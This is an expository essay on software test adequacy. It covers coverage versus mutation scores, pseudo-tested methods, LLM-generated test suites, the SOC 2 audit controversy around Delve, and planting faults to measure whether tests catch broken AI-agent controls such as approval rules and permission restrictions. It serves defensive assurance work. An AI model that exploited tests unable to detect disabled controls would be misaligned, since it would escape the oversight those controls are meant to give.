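Part of the correlation also comes from how mutation testing works. A tool spreads mutants through a program roughly in proportion to the number of statements, and a test can't kill a mutant in a statement it never runs. If tests killed every mutant they reached, a suite with 60% statement coverage would have a mutation score of about 60%. Groce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the comparison of projects, acknowledge that real faults may not be spread so evenly. They expect coverage to correlate less strongly with real faults than with mutants.

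Gopinath and colleagues found that adding suite size to their model did not improve on the predictions from statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubt that this result is conclusive, because size and coverage are correlated, and whichever enters the model second will seem to add little.

### Real faults instead of mutants

Studies using real faults led to a similar disagreement over mutation scores. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for changes that fixed a bug. They kept 357 faults that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. They then built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed in only one test, which the developers had added or strengthened and which exposed the fault.

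In 258 of the 480 pairs (54%), the test that exposed the fault didn't raise statement coverage in the classes that the developers later fixed. A developer watching only the coverage percentage would have seen no benefit from writing that test. The 54% figure probably makes coverage look less useful than it is, because the existing tests had already missed every fault in the collection. Faults that developers had caught earlier by testing unexecuted code would not be in the sample.

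Mutants did better, since for 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants at all. Just and colleagues also used automated tools to generate about 35,000 suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, even after the researchers controlled for statement coverage, but they did not control for the number of tests.

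Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, did control for suite size. They studied 231 real faults in the same five Java programs, along with faults in four C programs. For each Java fault, they combined the developers' tests and automatically generated tests into one large pool and drew random suites of various sizes from it. Mutation score had a moderate to strong correlation with detecting the fault when they ignored suite size, but the correlation was weak or negligible when they held size constant.

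However, they also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. They say the correlations were weak partly because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. A mutation score gives every mutant the same weight, so the few that matter have little effect on it. A percentage of controls tested has the same weakness if only a few of the listed controls would prevent the agent from causing a serious accident.

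### How fixing the number of tests can hide a real relation

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues tried to resolve both disputes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020). Their group includes researchers from three of the four studies above, and the fourth study's team shared its data with them.

They argue that fixing the number of tests is a mistake. Developers write tests to run new code or to reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number, so coverage and the number of tests grow together. In the approval program, for example, every suite of one test has 50% branch coverage. A researcher who compared only one-test suites would find no correlation between branch coverage and anything else, because branch coverage would never vary.

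The number of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer can merge or split tests without changing what they check. A company can do the same with the controls on its list.

Chen and colleagues found a further problem in studies of individual faults, such as the one by Papadakis and colleagues. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, while its mutation score can take many values. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a score like this can't reach 1, even if the two are as closely related as possible. If the scores follow a bell curve, and *p* is the share of suites that detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

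r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π·p·(1 − p))

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault. It falls to 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do, and keeps falling as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

One of their examples is Closure-100, a fault in the Closure compiler. Its pool has 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect the fault. A suite containing a tenth of the pool misses the fault only if it includes none of those 23 tests. The chance of this is about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of such suites detect the fault. The highest possible correlation with mutation score is then 0.56. In this table, the last column shows what Chen and colleagues measured, and the two columns before it follow from their formulas:

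| Tests in the suite, as a share of the pool | Suites that detect the fault | Highest possible correlation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The measured correlation drops from 0.45 to 0.12 as suites grow, but at every size it is between 55% and 59% of the maximum possible. It shrinks because almost every large suite detects the fault, whatever its mutation score, which leaves little for the score to predict. Chen and colleagues warn against using such ratios as a correction, since the exact maximum depends on how the scores are distributed. When they let suite size vary between 0% and 20% of the pool, the correlation was 0.70.

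Another fault, Lang-51, shows the opposite pattern. Only one test in its pool detects it, so most suites miss it and large suites are more informative than small ones. The correlation was 0.39 when suite size varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was held constant. If the number of tests were the hidden cause of both high mutation scores and detected faults, holding it constant should have weakened the correlation for every fault.

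This is a strong reply to Papadakis and colleagues, because at most of the suite sizes they used, either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the suites detected the fault, for most faults. But a low maximum correlation only makes a small correlation poor evidence of a weak relation, without showing that the relation is strong.

The formula also doesn't explain the result for Joda Time. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed, not whether it detected one fault, so this maximum doesn't apply. A better objection is that their study compares random subsets of the same test suite, which nobody has to choose between. Joda Time has 3,857 tests, so any two suites of 3,000 share at least 2,143 tests, and the differences between them are due to chance.

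Groce and colleagues make this objection and illustrate it with real faults in SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. For each of two versions of the engine, they had 192 test suites, each produced by 30 minutes of random test generation. Half the suites came from a standard generator and half from an improved method. The correlation between branch coverage and the number of faults found was 0.31 for one version and 0.36 for the other. When they looked at each method separately, the correlation nearly disappeared in three of the four combinations of method and version. Coverage was useful for identifying the better method, but mostly not for predicting which suites from the same method would find more faults.

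They regard this as good enough for many purposes, because developers usually want to compare methods, not runs. It does suggest that coverage can be a sign of good testing without being its cause. If so, a team that raises coverage only to meet a target may not get the better testing that usually accompanies higher coverage.

### Choosing tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

Chen and colleagues tested whether coverage is useful beyond increasing the number of tests. They used the same 231 Java faults and built suites one test at a time from tests that developers had written. For a coverage-based suite, they looked through the tests in random order, added the first one that ran code no test already in the suite had run, and repeated this until no remaining test ran new code. For a mutation-based suite, they did the same with mutants. They built 100 suites of each kind for every fault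 and compared them at each step with random suites of the same size.

Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both beat random selection. While there was still reachable code to execute, choosing by coverage detected faults at least as often as choosing by mutants. But running all the reachable code takes fewer tests than killing all the killable mutants, so coverage stopped helping much sooner. After that, mutants could still be used to find useful tests. The best strategy was to choose by coverage until no test could increase it and then switch to mutants, which is similar to what Google does.

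They also checked how much a suite's ability to detect the fault drops when someone trims it to the tests that a criterion requires. Suites that still killed the same mutants mostly kept that ability, while suites that only kept their coverage lost a substantial part of it. A smaller suite can therefore be much worse at detecting faults than a larger one with identical coverage.

Chen and colleagues introduce *probabilistic coupling* to explain such differences. A tester may have a goal, such as running a certain statement or killing a certain mutant. The probabilistic coupling between that goal and a real fault is the probability that a test that meets the goal also detects the fault. It is 1 if every such test detects the fault, and 0 if none does.

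Take the approval program, which wrongly allows an unapproved action scored 7. Suppose the tester can choose from four tests, only one of which detects the fault:

| | Score 9, unapproved | Score 2, unapproved | Score 9, approved | Score 7, unapproved | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detects the fault** | no | no | no | yes | |
| Goal: run the first statement | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/4 |
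| Goal: make the "if" line true | yes | no | no | no | 0 |
| Goal: make the "if" line false | no | yes | yes | yes | 1/3 |
| Goal: kill the mutant "below 7" | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Goal: kill the mutant "at or above 7" | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

Three of the tests make the "if" line false, and one of those three detects the fault, so the coupling is 1/3. A tester who picks tests at random to reach full branch coverage will therefore find the fault one time in three, while one who requires a test that kills the mutant "at or above 7" will always find it.

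Chen and colleagues use the highest coupling of any goal, so that goals unrelated to the fault don't lower the result. In this example, it is 1/3 for the coverage goals and 1 for the mutants. Across the 231 real faults, the highest coupling was close to the actual probability that a suite meeting all the goals would detect the fault.

On the company's list of 100 controls, the goal is only to test the approval rule, which any of the four tests would do. The coupling between this goal and the fault is 1/4. Even that is generous, because it depends on which tests are available. The fault appears in only one of the 20 combinations of score and approval, so a tester who chose a combination at random would find it 5% of the time.

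Probabilistic coupling can only be calculated for known faults. The experiments with mutants and past bugs also don't show whether programs with higher coverage fail less often after release.

### AI-written tests with 100% coverage

Language models can now write a test suite in seconds, which makes high coverage easy to reach. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic write tests for 100 Python classes (a class is a self-contained unit of code). They used ten model configurations and four prompts, which gave 4,000 suites. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

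For every combination of model and prompt, the median suite had 100% line and branch coverage. This isn't surprising, since two of the four prompts asked for full coverage and a third asked for high coverage. Mutation scores varied more, averaging between 84% and 96% depending on the model and prompt. Their correlation was 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage, so line coverage accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

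Running the code still matters despite the low correlation, because a suite that ran only half of a class couldn't have killed any mutants in the other half. But nearly all the suites ran nearly all the code, so the remaining differences in their mutation scores had to come from something else, such as which inputs the tests used and what they checked. Human-written suites for the same classes showed the same pattern, covering 99% of lines but killing 88% of mutants on average. The comparison with the models isn't exact, because different suites ran successfully on different classes.

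The number of tests was no better a guide, since suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31). With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking wrote an average of 56 tests per class and killed 94% of the mutants, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning wrote about 16 and killed 93%. The negative correlation may arise partly because models write more tests for complicated classes whose mutants are harder to kill.

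The coverage figures also include only the 2,099 of 4,000 suites that ran well enough to complete the mutation testing. Many of the others failed because of simple errors, such as importing a class under the wrong name. Al-Ahmad and colleagues report these failures as one of their main results, but a vendor could describe the same data as "median coverage of 100%" without mentioning that 48% of the suites were excluded.

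### What a gap in coverage reveals

Low coverage is much easier to interpret than high coverage. If no test runs a statement, no test can detect a fault in it. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find the parts of a program that need more testing, and advise against setting a fixed percentage as a target.

One of the two notorious security faults that Groce and colleagues compare was in Apple's iOS, where someone had accidentally duplicated a line that read "goto fail". The extra line made the program skip the check of a secure connection's signature and report success. The statement that performed the check could never run, so any coverage report would have marked it as untested. Somebody would still have had to act on the report, and Groce and colleagues can imagine a developer dismissing the gap because that part of the code is difficult to test.

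The other fault is Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL. A computer could send a server a short message, greatly overstate its length, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message together with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and private keys. Tests that sent messages with correct lengths could run every statement and branch around the fault and still pass. A suite able to detect Heartbleed would probably have had the same coverage as one that wasn't, and Groce and colleagues doubt that mutation testing would have helped either.

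The same could happen with the company's controls. If one of the 95 it tested works only when the information it receives is true, and every test used true information, the company still lists that control as tested and passed.

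## Tests that are carried out but would not notice a failure

A test can run a piece of code without checking what the code does. The code then counts as covered, even though the test would still pass if the code stopped working. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) measured how common this is by deleting code and seeing whether any test failed.

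### Methods that do nothing and still pass

A Java program consists largely of methods, short named procedures that other parts of the program can call. Niedermayr and colleagues describe a calculator that stores a number, starting at 0. One of its methods adds to the number, and another checks whether the number is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This runs every statement and every branch, so coverage is 100%. But if the programmer left the adding method empty, the number would stay at 0, which is also even, and the test would still pass.

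Niedermayr and colleagues call a method like this *pseudo-tested*, meaning that at least one test runs it but no test fails when its whole body is removed. This case is easy to fix with a test that adds 5 and checks that the result is odd, because that test would fail if the adding method did nothing.

To find pseudo-tested methods in real programs, the researchers first added logging statements and ran all the tests once to record which tests run which methods. They dropped any test that failed in this run. Then they removed the body of one method at a time and ran every test that reaches it. If a method had to return a result, they made two versions that each always return one fixed value, such as "false" and "true", or 0 and 1 for a number. The method counted as tested if any test failed on either version. They left out methods too simple to be worth testing, such as those that only read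 or set one value, and most methods that return complex objects.

A method that isn't pseudo-tested can still have very weak tests. The calculator's check for even numbers counts as tested because the test fails if the check always returns "false", but the test would still pass if the check always returned "true".

The study covered 14 open-source programs. Six had unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. For the other eight, Niedermayr and colleagues used system tests, which run the whole program and compare the end result with the expected one. On average, 11% of the methods that unit tests ran were pseudo-tested, compared with 35% for system tests. The programs with system tests also varied much more, from 6% to 71%. These are six of the 14:

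| Program | Type of test | Methods run by tests | Share of those that are pseudo-tested | Methods effectively tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Commons Lang | unit | 93.0% | 1.9% | 91.3% |
| Apache Commons Math | unit | 84.8% | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| ConQAT Engine Core | unit | 50.0% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
| DaisyDiff | system | 49.8% | 6.4% | 46.7% |
| Predictor | system | 72.4% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| LittleProxy | system | 45.4% | 71.4% | 13.0% |

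The last column is the coverage multiplied by the share of methods that aren't pseudo-tested, assuming the methods left out of the experiment are similar to the rest. DaisyDiff and LittleProxy have almost the same coverage, but DaisyDiff's tests check a share of its program that is more than three times as large. Predictor has much higher coverage than DaisyDiff but a smaller share of effectively tested methods.

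System tests do worse because each one runs much of the program and checks only the final output, so many methods can break without changing the result. Niedermayr and colleagues conclude that method coverage is a reasonable guide to how effective unit tests are, but not to how effective system tests are. The 35% probably overstates the problem for the programs as a whole, because some of them also had unit tests that the study ignored. A system test can still catch a fault that makes a pseudo-tested method crash. LittleProxy's 71% comes from only 49 methods.

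The researchers also used each pseudo-tested method's name to rate its importance. In 11 of the 14 programs, they rated more than half of these methods as medium or high. They rated methods that validate input as low, because these have little influence on how a program normally runs. I would expect the reverse for AI controls, because the company relies on checks on what an agent may do.

Suppose the company's approval rule were a method that stops forbidden actions and otherwise does nothing. If every test used a permitted action, someone could delete the method's body and all the tests would still pass.

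A trial of a complete AI agent resembles a system test. If the agent pays an invoice correctly in a trial, the payment may have passed through the approval rule, the output filter, the log and the network barrier, but it would also have gone through with all four switched off. A company that counts every control involved in a successful trial as tested could therefore add four controls to its total without having checked any of them. The company can look for this problem with the procedure used on Java methods, although the rates found for those methods don't carry over to controls. In a safe copy of the system, it can switch off one control at a time, which is the crudest way to plant a known fault, and see whether any of its tests fail.

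### AI-written tests for 318 real bugs

Deleting a method's body shows whether tests would notice a complete failure, but most real bugs are subtler. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined whether coverage and mutation scores indicate which AI-written tests catch real bugs in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They used 318 methods from 17 open-source Java projects. Each method had a version with a real bug and a later version in which its developers had fixed it.

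Eleven AI models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, wrote tests for the code. Two of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 configurations. For every method, each configuration wrote one test suite from the repaired version and one from the faulty version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

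Tests written from the repaired version show how well a model protects correct code against later mistakes. For these tests, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation between each score and the share of bugs detected. The scale is Pearson's *r*, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation:

| What they compared | Branch coverage and bugs detected | Mutation score and bugs detected |
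|---|---|---|
| The 13 configurations with each other | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random selections of suites from all models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Random selections of suites from one model | typically below 0.2 | below 0.4 |

Models whose tests covered more branches also tended to catch more bugs, but coverage was little help in comparing suites from the same model. Because each random selection contained suites for 100 of the methods, the low correlation within a model means that coverage hardly indicates which methods the model has tested well. Groce and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their suites for Mozilla's JavaScript engine.

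Zhao and colleagues set out to replicate two older studies, one by Inozemtseva and Holmes and one by Papadakis and colleagues, but found that the number of tests made less difference. With every suite cut to ten tests, the correlations between configurations were 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.83 for mutation score. With three tests per suite, they were 0.68 and 0.70. Zhao and colleagues think the results differ because the suites were built differently. Each of their suites tests a single method, so its size depends largely on how much there is to test. The older studies drew tests at random, so a bigger suite covered more code and caught more faults simply because it contained more tests. This supports Chen and colleagues' objection to fixing the number of tests.

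The correlation of 0.86 should be treated with some caution because it comes from only 13 points. Even if these were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.96, and they aren't fully independent, since two models appear twice. It is also the highest of several correlations for coverage. The correlation was 0.62 for statement coverage and 0.57 for a stricter measure based on conditions. The 0.86 comes from averaging the coverage percentages of the methods. When Zhao and colleagues instead added up the branches of all methods, so that long methods counted for more, the correlation for branch coverage was 0.54. There is good evidence that coverage is related to which model writes better tests for correct code, but the strength of that relationship is uncertain.

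### A test that expects the bug

Developers who ask for tests usually don't know whether their code is correct, and often want to use the tests to find out. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the test suites that the models had written from the faulty versions. Coverage now correlated only weakly with detecting the bug in every comparison, including the one between models. Zhao and colleagues don't report these coefficients, but they call correlations below 0.4 weak.

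Mutation scores don't show whether tests would catch a fault already in the program. Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether its tests then fail. The tests must first pass on the original program, because otherwise a failure wouldn't show that they had detected the change. If the original program is faulty, this requirement excludes the tests that expose the fault.

One of the bugs was in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java has several types of object that can hold text, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should compare only their contents. For example, "abc" in a String should equal "abc" in a StringBuilder. The faulty version returned "false" for this pair because it used String's own comparison, which returns "true" only if the other object is also a String.

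The same model wrote a test with these two objects from each version of the code:

| Code the model saw | Result the test expects | Test on the faulty version | Test on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired version | equal | fails | passes |
| Faulty version | not equal | passes | fails |

The two tests use the same inputs, so on any given version of the program they run the same statements, take the same branches and have identical coverage. They differ only in the expected result, which coverage doesn't measure. The first test expects the correct result and catches the bug. The second expects the incorrect result that the bug produces, so it passes, and it would start to fail if a developer later repaired the method. The developer might then conclude that the repair had broken something.

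The model treated the code as its own oracle, like the tester who copied the approval program's wrong output into a test. Models don't always do this. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that models can write tests that expose a bug even when they see only the faulty code, though less often than when they see the correct code. Hossain and colleagues, also cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that documentation helps a model work out what the code is supposed to do. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But a model that sees only the code has little apart from names and comments to help it infer what the developer intended.

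Most published evaluations avoid this problem by assuming that the code is correct. Of the 16 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only one considered code that might already be faulty, and only four measured the detection of real bugs. A high score from the others is evidence that a model can protect working code, but much weaker evidence that it can find faults in broken code.

### Testing a control against its own description

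A test can also miss a failure when a company tests a control against the control's own description. Suppose the company describes its output filter as blocking any message that contains a name from a list of confidential projects. A tester sends one message with a listed name, which the filter blocks, and one without, which it lets through. Both results match the description, so the control passes.

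If the second message contained a customer's bank details, the tester would have recorded a leak as correct behaviour, just as the model recorded the wrong result of the text comparison. If an engineer later improved the filter to block bank details too, this test would fail. The filter would be operating as described, but its design would be deficient, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. A tester who started from the harm, with a requirement such as "no customer's bank details may leave the company", would have expected the filter to block the message and found the gap.

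This is an analogy, since Zhao and colleagues tested Java methods, not governance controls. It fits best where the same people write the control's description, choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass. It fits a SOC 2 audit less well, because the auditor works from outside criteria and is supposed to judge design as well as operation.

### Tests written to reach a percentage

A developer who has to reach a coverage target can write tests that run the code but check nothing. Niedermayr and colleagues cite the software author Martin Fowler on tests without assertions, the lines that compare a result with the expected one. Such tests raise coverage but show only whether the program crashes.

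Tools that generate tests automatically can produce a less obvious version of the same problem. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared suites that a tool had generated to satisfy coverage criteria with random suites of the same size. Results were inconsistent across the seven example systems, and the random suites often found as many faults or more. Coverage was more useful as a supplement to random testing. When the researchers generated random tests first and then kept a subset that achieved the coverage, it detected up to 13.5% more faults than the suites generated for coverage.

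A criterion called observable MC/DC also produced better results. It requires the effect of each condition to reach something that the test checks. This addresses the weakness behind pseudo-tested methods, where the code runs but no test checks what it did.

Chen and colleagues found that choosing tests by coverage beats choosing them at random. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because they chose from tests that developers had already written, presumably to check something. An input generated only to reach a particular branch isn't designed to check anything, and the tool may stop at the first input that gets there.

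### Identical SOC 2 reports

Audits can also become a way to reach a desired result. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described a market in which dozens of software vendors help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, some promising "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accountancy firms and can't sign the reports, so some have built networks of firms that sign them.

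The software can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves auditors from asking for dozens of screenshots. Vendors argue that it makes SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants in the article worry that the promised speed pressures auditors to tick boxes, and that rushed examinations rely too much on the client's word. One of them, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source would be identical except for the client's logo. These accountants compete with the cheap, high-volume firms, so they stand to gain from the criticism, but the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has since acted on the same concern.

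In April 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explained that an auditor could breach the AICPA's code of conduct by letting a vendor set the audit fee, impose a fixed deadline, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. Promising clients a "100% pass rate" may also breach the code, and the auditor is still responsible if the promise appears only in the vendor's marketing. Such a promise is a particularly clear sign of a test that would not notice a failure, because the vendor announces the result before anyone has looked at the controls.

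The AICPA then alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the May 2026 alert concerns firms that use the same reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures in their examinations, whatever the client's circumstances. Such examinations don't meet professional standards, and a reviewer should class them as "nonconforming".

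The chance of noticing a failure depends on the sample size. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to review every change to its code, but 5% of changes skip the review. An auditor who picks five changes at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one of these. With 25 changes, the chance is 72%. The company could count the control as tested in both cases. An audit firm that always samples five, however risky the client, will therefore miss many controls that regularly fail.

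The alert warns that reading a single file is often not enough to detect these problems, because a report copied from a template can look reasonable by itself. If there are signs of elevated risk, reviewers may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with one another and with earlier years. This is a little like mutation testing, with the client changed instead of the code. If the clients differ but the risk assessments, tests and results stay the same, the examination probably didn't depend on what the auditor found. The AICPA's articles don't estimate how many SOC 2 reports have this problem.

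### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In March 2026 an anonymous customer, writing in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), accused the company of fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and skipping major requirements while telling clients they had achieved "100% compliance". Delve denies the main allegations. The claim of "100% compliance" would be odd even if every client had excellent security, because SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", according to the Journal of Accountancy.

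Part of the article describes deepdelver's experience as a Delve customer. Delve's platform, deepdelver says, supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and the same ten default risks for every client. Deepdelver's company could also publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and simulations of data recovery, neither of which had happened. Deepdelver admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them.

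The rest of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally made public, which linked to hundreds of draft reports. The author and other customers counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about security software in 493. Of the 494, 259 were Type II reports, which cover a period of operation. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the operation of the same four controls because no event during the period had required their use. Apparently, none of the clients had had a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer.

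Each of these statements is plausible for a single company, but much less so for all 259 together. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million. One of the four controls was having cyber insurance. According to the reports, this could not be tested because no incident had occurred, but an auditor could ask to see the policy.

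Delve's chief executive told customers that the claims were "falsified" and that the leak had "no impact to the validity of your audit report". He said the leaked documents were drafts that had become public through human error. Inc. reports that Delve has also publicly disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

Templates could well explain why 493 reports describe security software in the same words. They explain identical test results less well, unless the auditors replaced the draft results with their own before signing. deepdelver compared the draft and final reports of several clients and found that only the signature differed. This is the most damaging evidence if it holds for the other clients, but deepdelver is anonymous and chose which reports to compare. One client had replaced the standard description of its systems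 with a detailed one of its own, yet its report still contained the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the rest.

The author's account also suggests who might notice a worthless report. Some large customers ticked a box and never read the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The author's company could not honestly provide these, so it lost several deals. Corporate Compliance Insights says at least one public company reportedly cited a SOC 2 audit in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission based on a Delve report.

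According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said in a further statement on 4 April 2026 that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. It has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. ComplianceHub describes a class action that connects Delve with a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. The allegations about Delve's reports remain unproven, and Workplace Privacy Report described the situation as still unfolding. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

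## Planting known faults to measure how much AI tests catch

A company can check its tests by putting a known flaw into a copy of its system, running the usual tests without telling the testers, and recording whether they find it. Repeating this many times gives a catch rate, the share of planted flaws that the tests found. When the flaws are small changes to a program, the test suite's catch rate is called a mutation score. The same method works for an approval rule, an AI model or an airport checkpoint.

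A catch rate makes a clean result easier to interpret. All 95 of the company's tested controls passed, either because the controls work or because the tests are weak. Suppose ten of the 95 were broken. If each test had a 75% chance of catching a broken control, independently of the others, all ten would pass about one time in a million. With a 10% chance per test, all ten would pass 35% of the time.

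### Switching off the approval rule in a copy

To find out whether its tests would notice a broken approval rule, the company could proceed like this:

1. Engineers make several copies of the agent and its controls in a closed environment, where emails and payments go nowhere.
2. Testers run the usual tests several times on a copy they know to be unaltered, because an agent may act differently from one run to the next. This shows how often tests fail for ordinary reasons.
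3. Someone outside the testing team switches off the approval rule in some of the other copies and keeps a secret record of which ones.
4. The same person tries an unapproved action scored 9 on each altered copy, to confirm that it now goes through.
5. The testers run their usual tests on all the copies and report what they find.
6. The person with the record counts a catch only if the testers reported that unapproved actions got through. If they report this about an intact copy, it is a false alarm.
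7. Engineers delete the altered copies.

The last step matters because "inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there", according to the software engineering guide SWEBOK, as quoted in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*.

Engineers need to confirm that each planted fault is active, because some do nothing. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a way to plant faults in an agent's prompt, the written instructions it works from. A test first checks that the faulty prompt changes the agent's behaviour. About 13% of the intended faults failed this check and didn't count towards the score. Engineers also need runs on an unaltered copy to separate the effects of a planted fault from ordinary failures. *REGATTA* (2026), a system for planting faults in companies' AI agents, has no controlled comparison of this kind,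 so its users can't separate the two.

Secrecy is easy to get wrong. For *CrossAudit* (2026), researchers planted 43 defects in 20 of 30 artificial work samples and called the trial sealed. They withdrew that claim after an AI agent from a second vendor audited their work.

A team that watches only the overall pass rate can also miss a flaw that its tests detected. According to *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a flaw can lower the pass rate by no more than the share of tests that reach it and passed before the flaw was introduced. Suppose the company runs 200 trials of its agent, and only six involve an action that needs approval. Switching off the approval rule can lower the pass rate by at most 3 percentage points. If the team investigates only drops of 5 points or more, it will miss this flaw even if all six trials fail.

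Switching off the software also tests only part of the control, since the rule depends on an employee refusing bad requests. To test the employee's part, the company could slip a payment to an invented supplier into the employee's queue and see whether they approve it.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program still has, a method called fault seeding. Suppose the company plants 20 flaws in its controls. The tests find 15 of them, along with 30 flaws that nobody planted. If the tests also found 75% of the real flaws, then

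total real flaws = 30 ÷ (15/20) = 40

and 10 of them remain.

The sample of 20 is small. The exact 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%. Treating the 30 real flaws found as fixed, this implies a total of 33 to 59 real flaws, with 3 to 29 still not found. If the company had planted 100 flaws and found 75, the interval would be 65% to 83%. Both intervals assume that the tests find or miss each flaw independently, so planting 20 variations on one mistake would give much less information than planting 20 different mistakes.

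The larger uncertainty is whether the planted flaws are as easy to find as the real ones, which the calculation takes for granted. If a real flaw has only half the chance of being found, the tests found 37.5% of the real flaws, and the estimate changes a lot:

| Chance of finding a real flaw, compared with a planted one | Share of real flaws found | Estimated total | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
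| the same | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| half | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| a quarter | 18.75% | 160 | 130 |

Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) developed a statistical estimate for cases where planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones by a known ratio, and examined how sensitive the estimate is to that ratio. Nobody can measure the ratio for undiscovered flaws.

The formula is also useless when the tests find no real flaws, as with the company's 95 passes, because the estimated total is then zero whether the catch rate is 90% or 5%. The catch rate still shows how likely the tests would have been to find real flaws similar to the planted ones.

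### Loosened permissions in AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply mutation testing to AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes how to plant a fault in an agent's prompt, its tools, the underlying model or the context it receives. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in the rules that connect several agents, including the agents' permissions. Their experiment is the closest to switching off an approval rule.

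Kahani and Bagherzadeh used ten systems built with OpenAI's software for agents. One is a customer-service system in which one agent answers common questions and another changes seat bookings. The question-answering agent must not change bookings. A planted fault might remove that restriction, send customers to the wrong agent or make a tool return errors. They created 1,084 altered versions, ran each test three times and counted a fault as caught if at least two runs showed a difference.

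They compared four test suites. Three were simple imitations of common practice, and the fourth had a test for every agent, tool, handover and restriction:

| Test suite | Changes in how agents work together: share caught | Forbidden actions that became possible: share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a developer's quick checks | 72% | 56% |
| Imitation of tests of task success | 56% | 50% |
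| Random tenth of the full suite | 49% | 40% |
| Full suite | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because the experiment counted only faults that at least one of the suite's tests could reveal. The score therefore doesn't show that the suite would catch every real fault. Part of the suite's lead also comes from its size. It is far larger than the others, with 13 tests for the customer-service system compared with five for the imitation of task-success tests.

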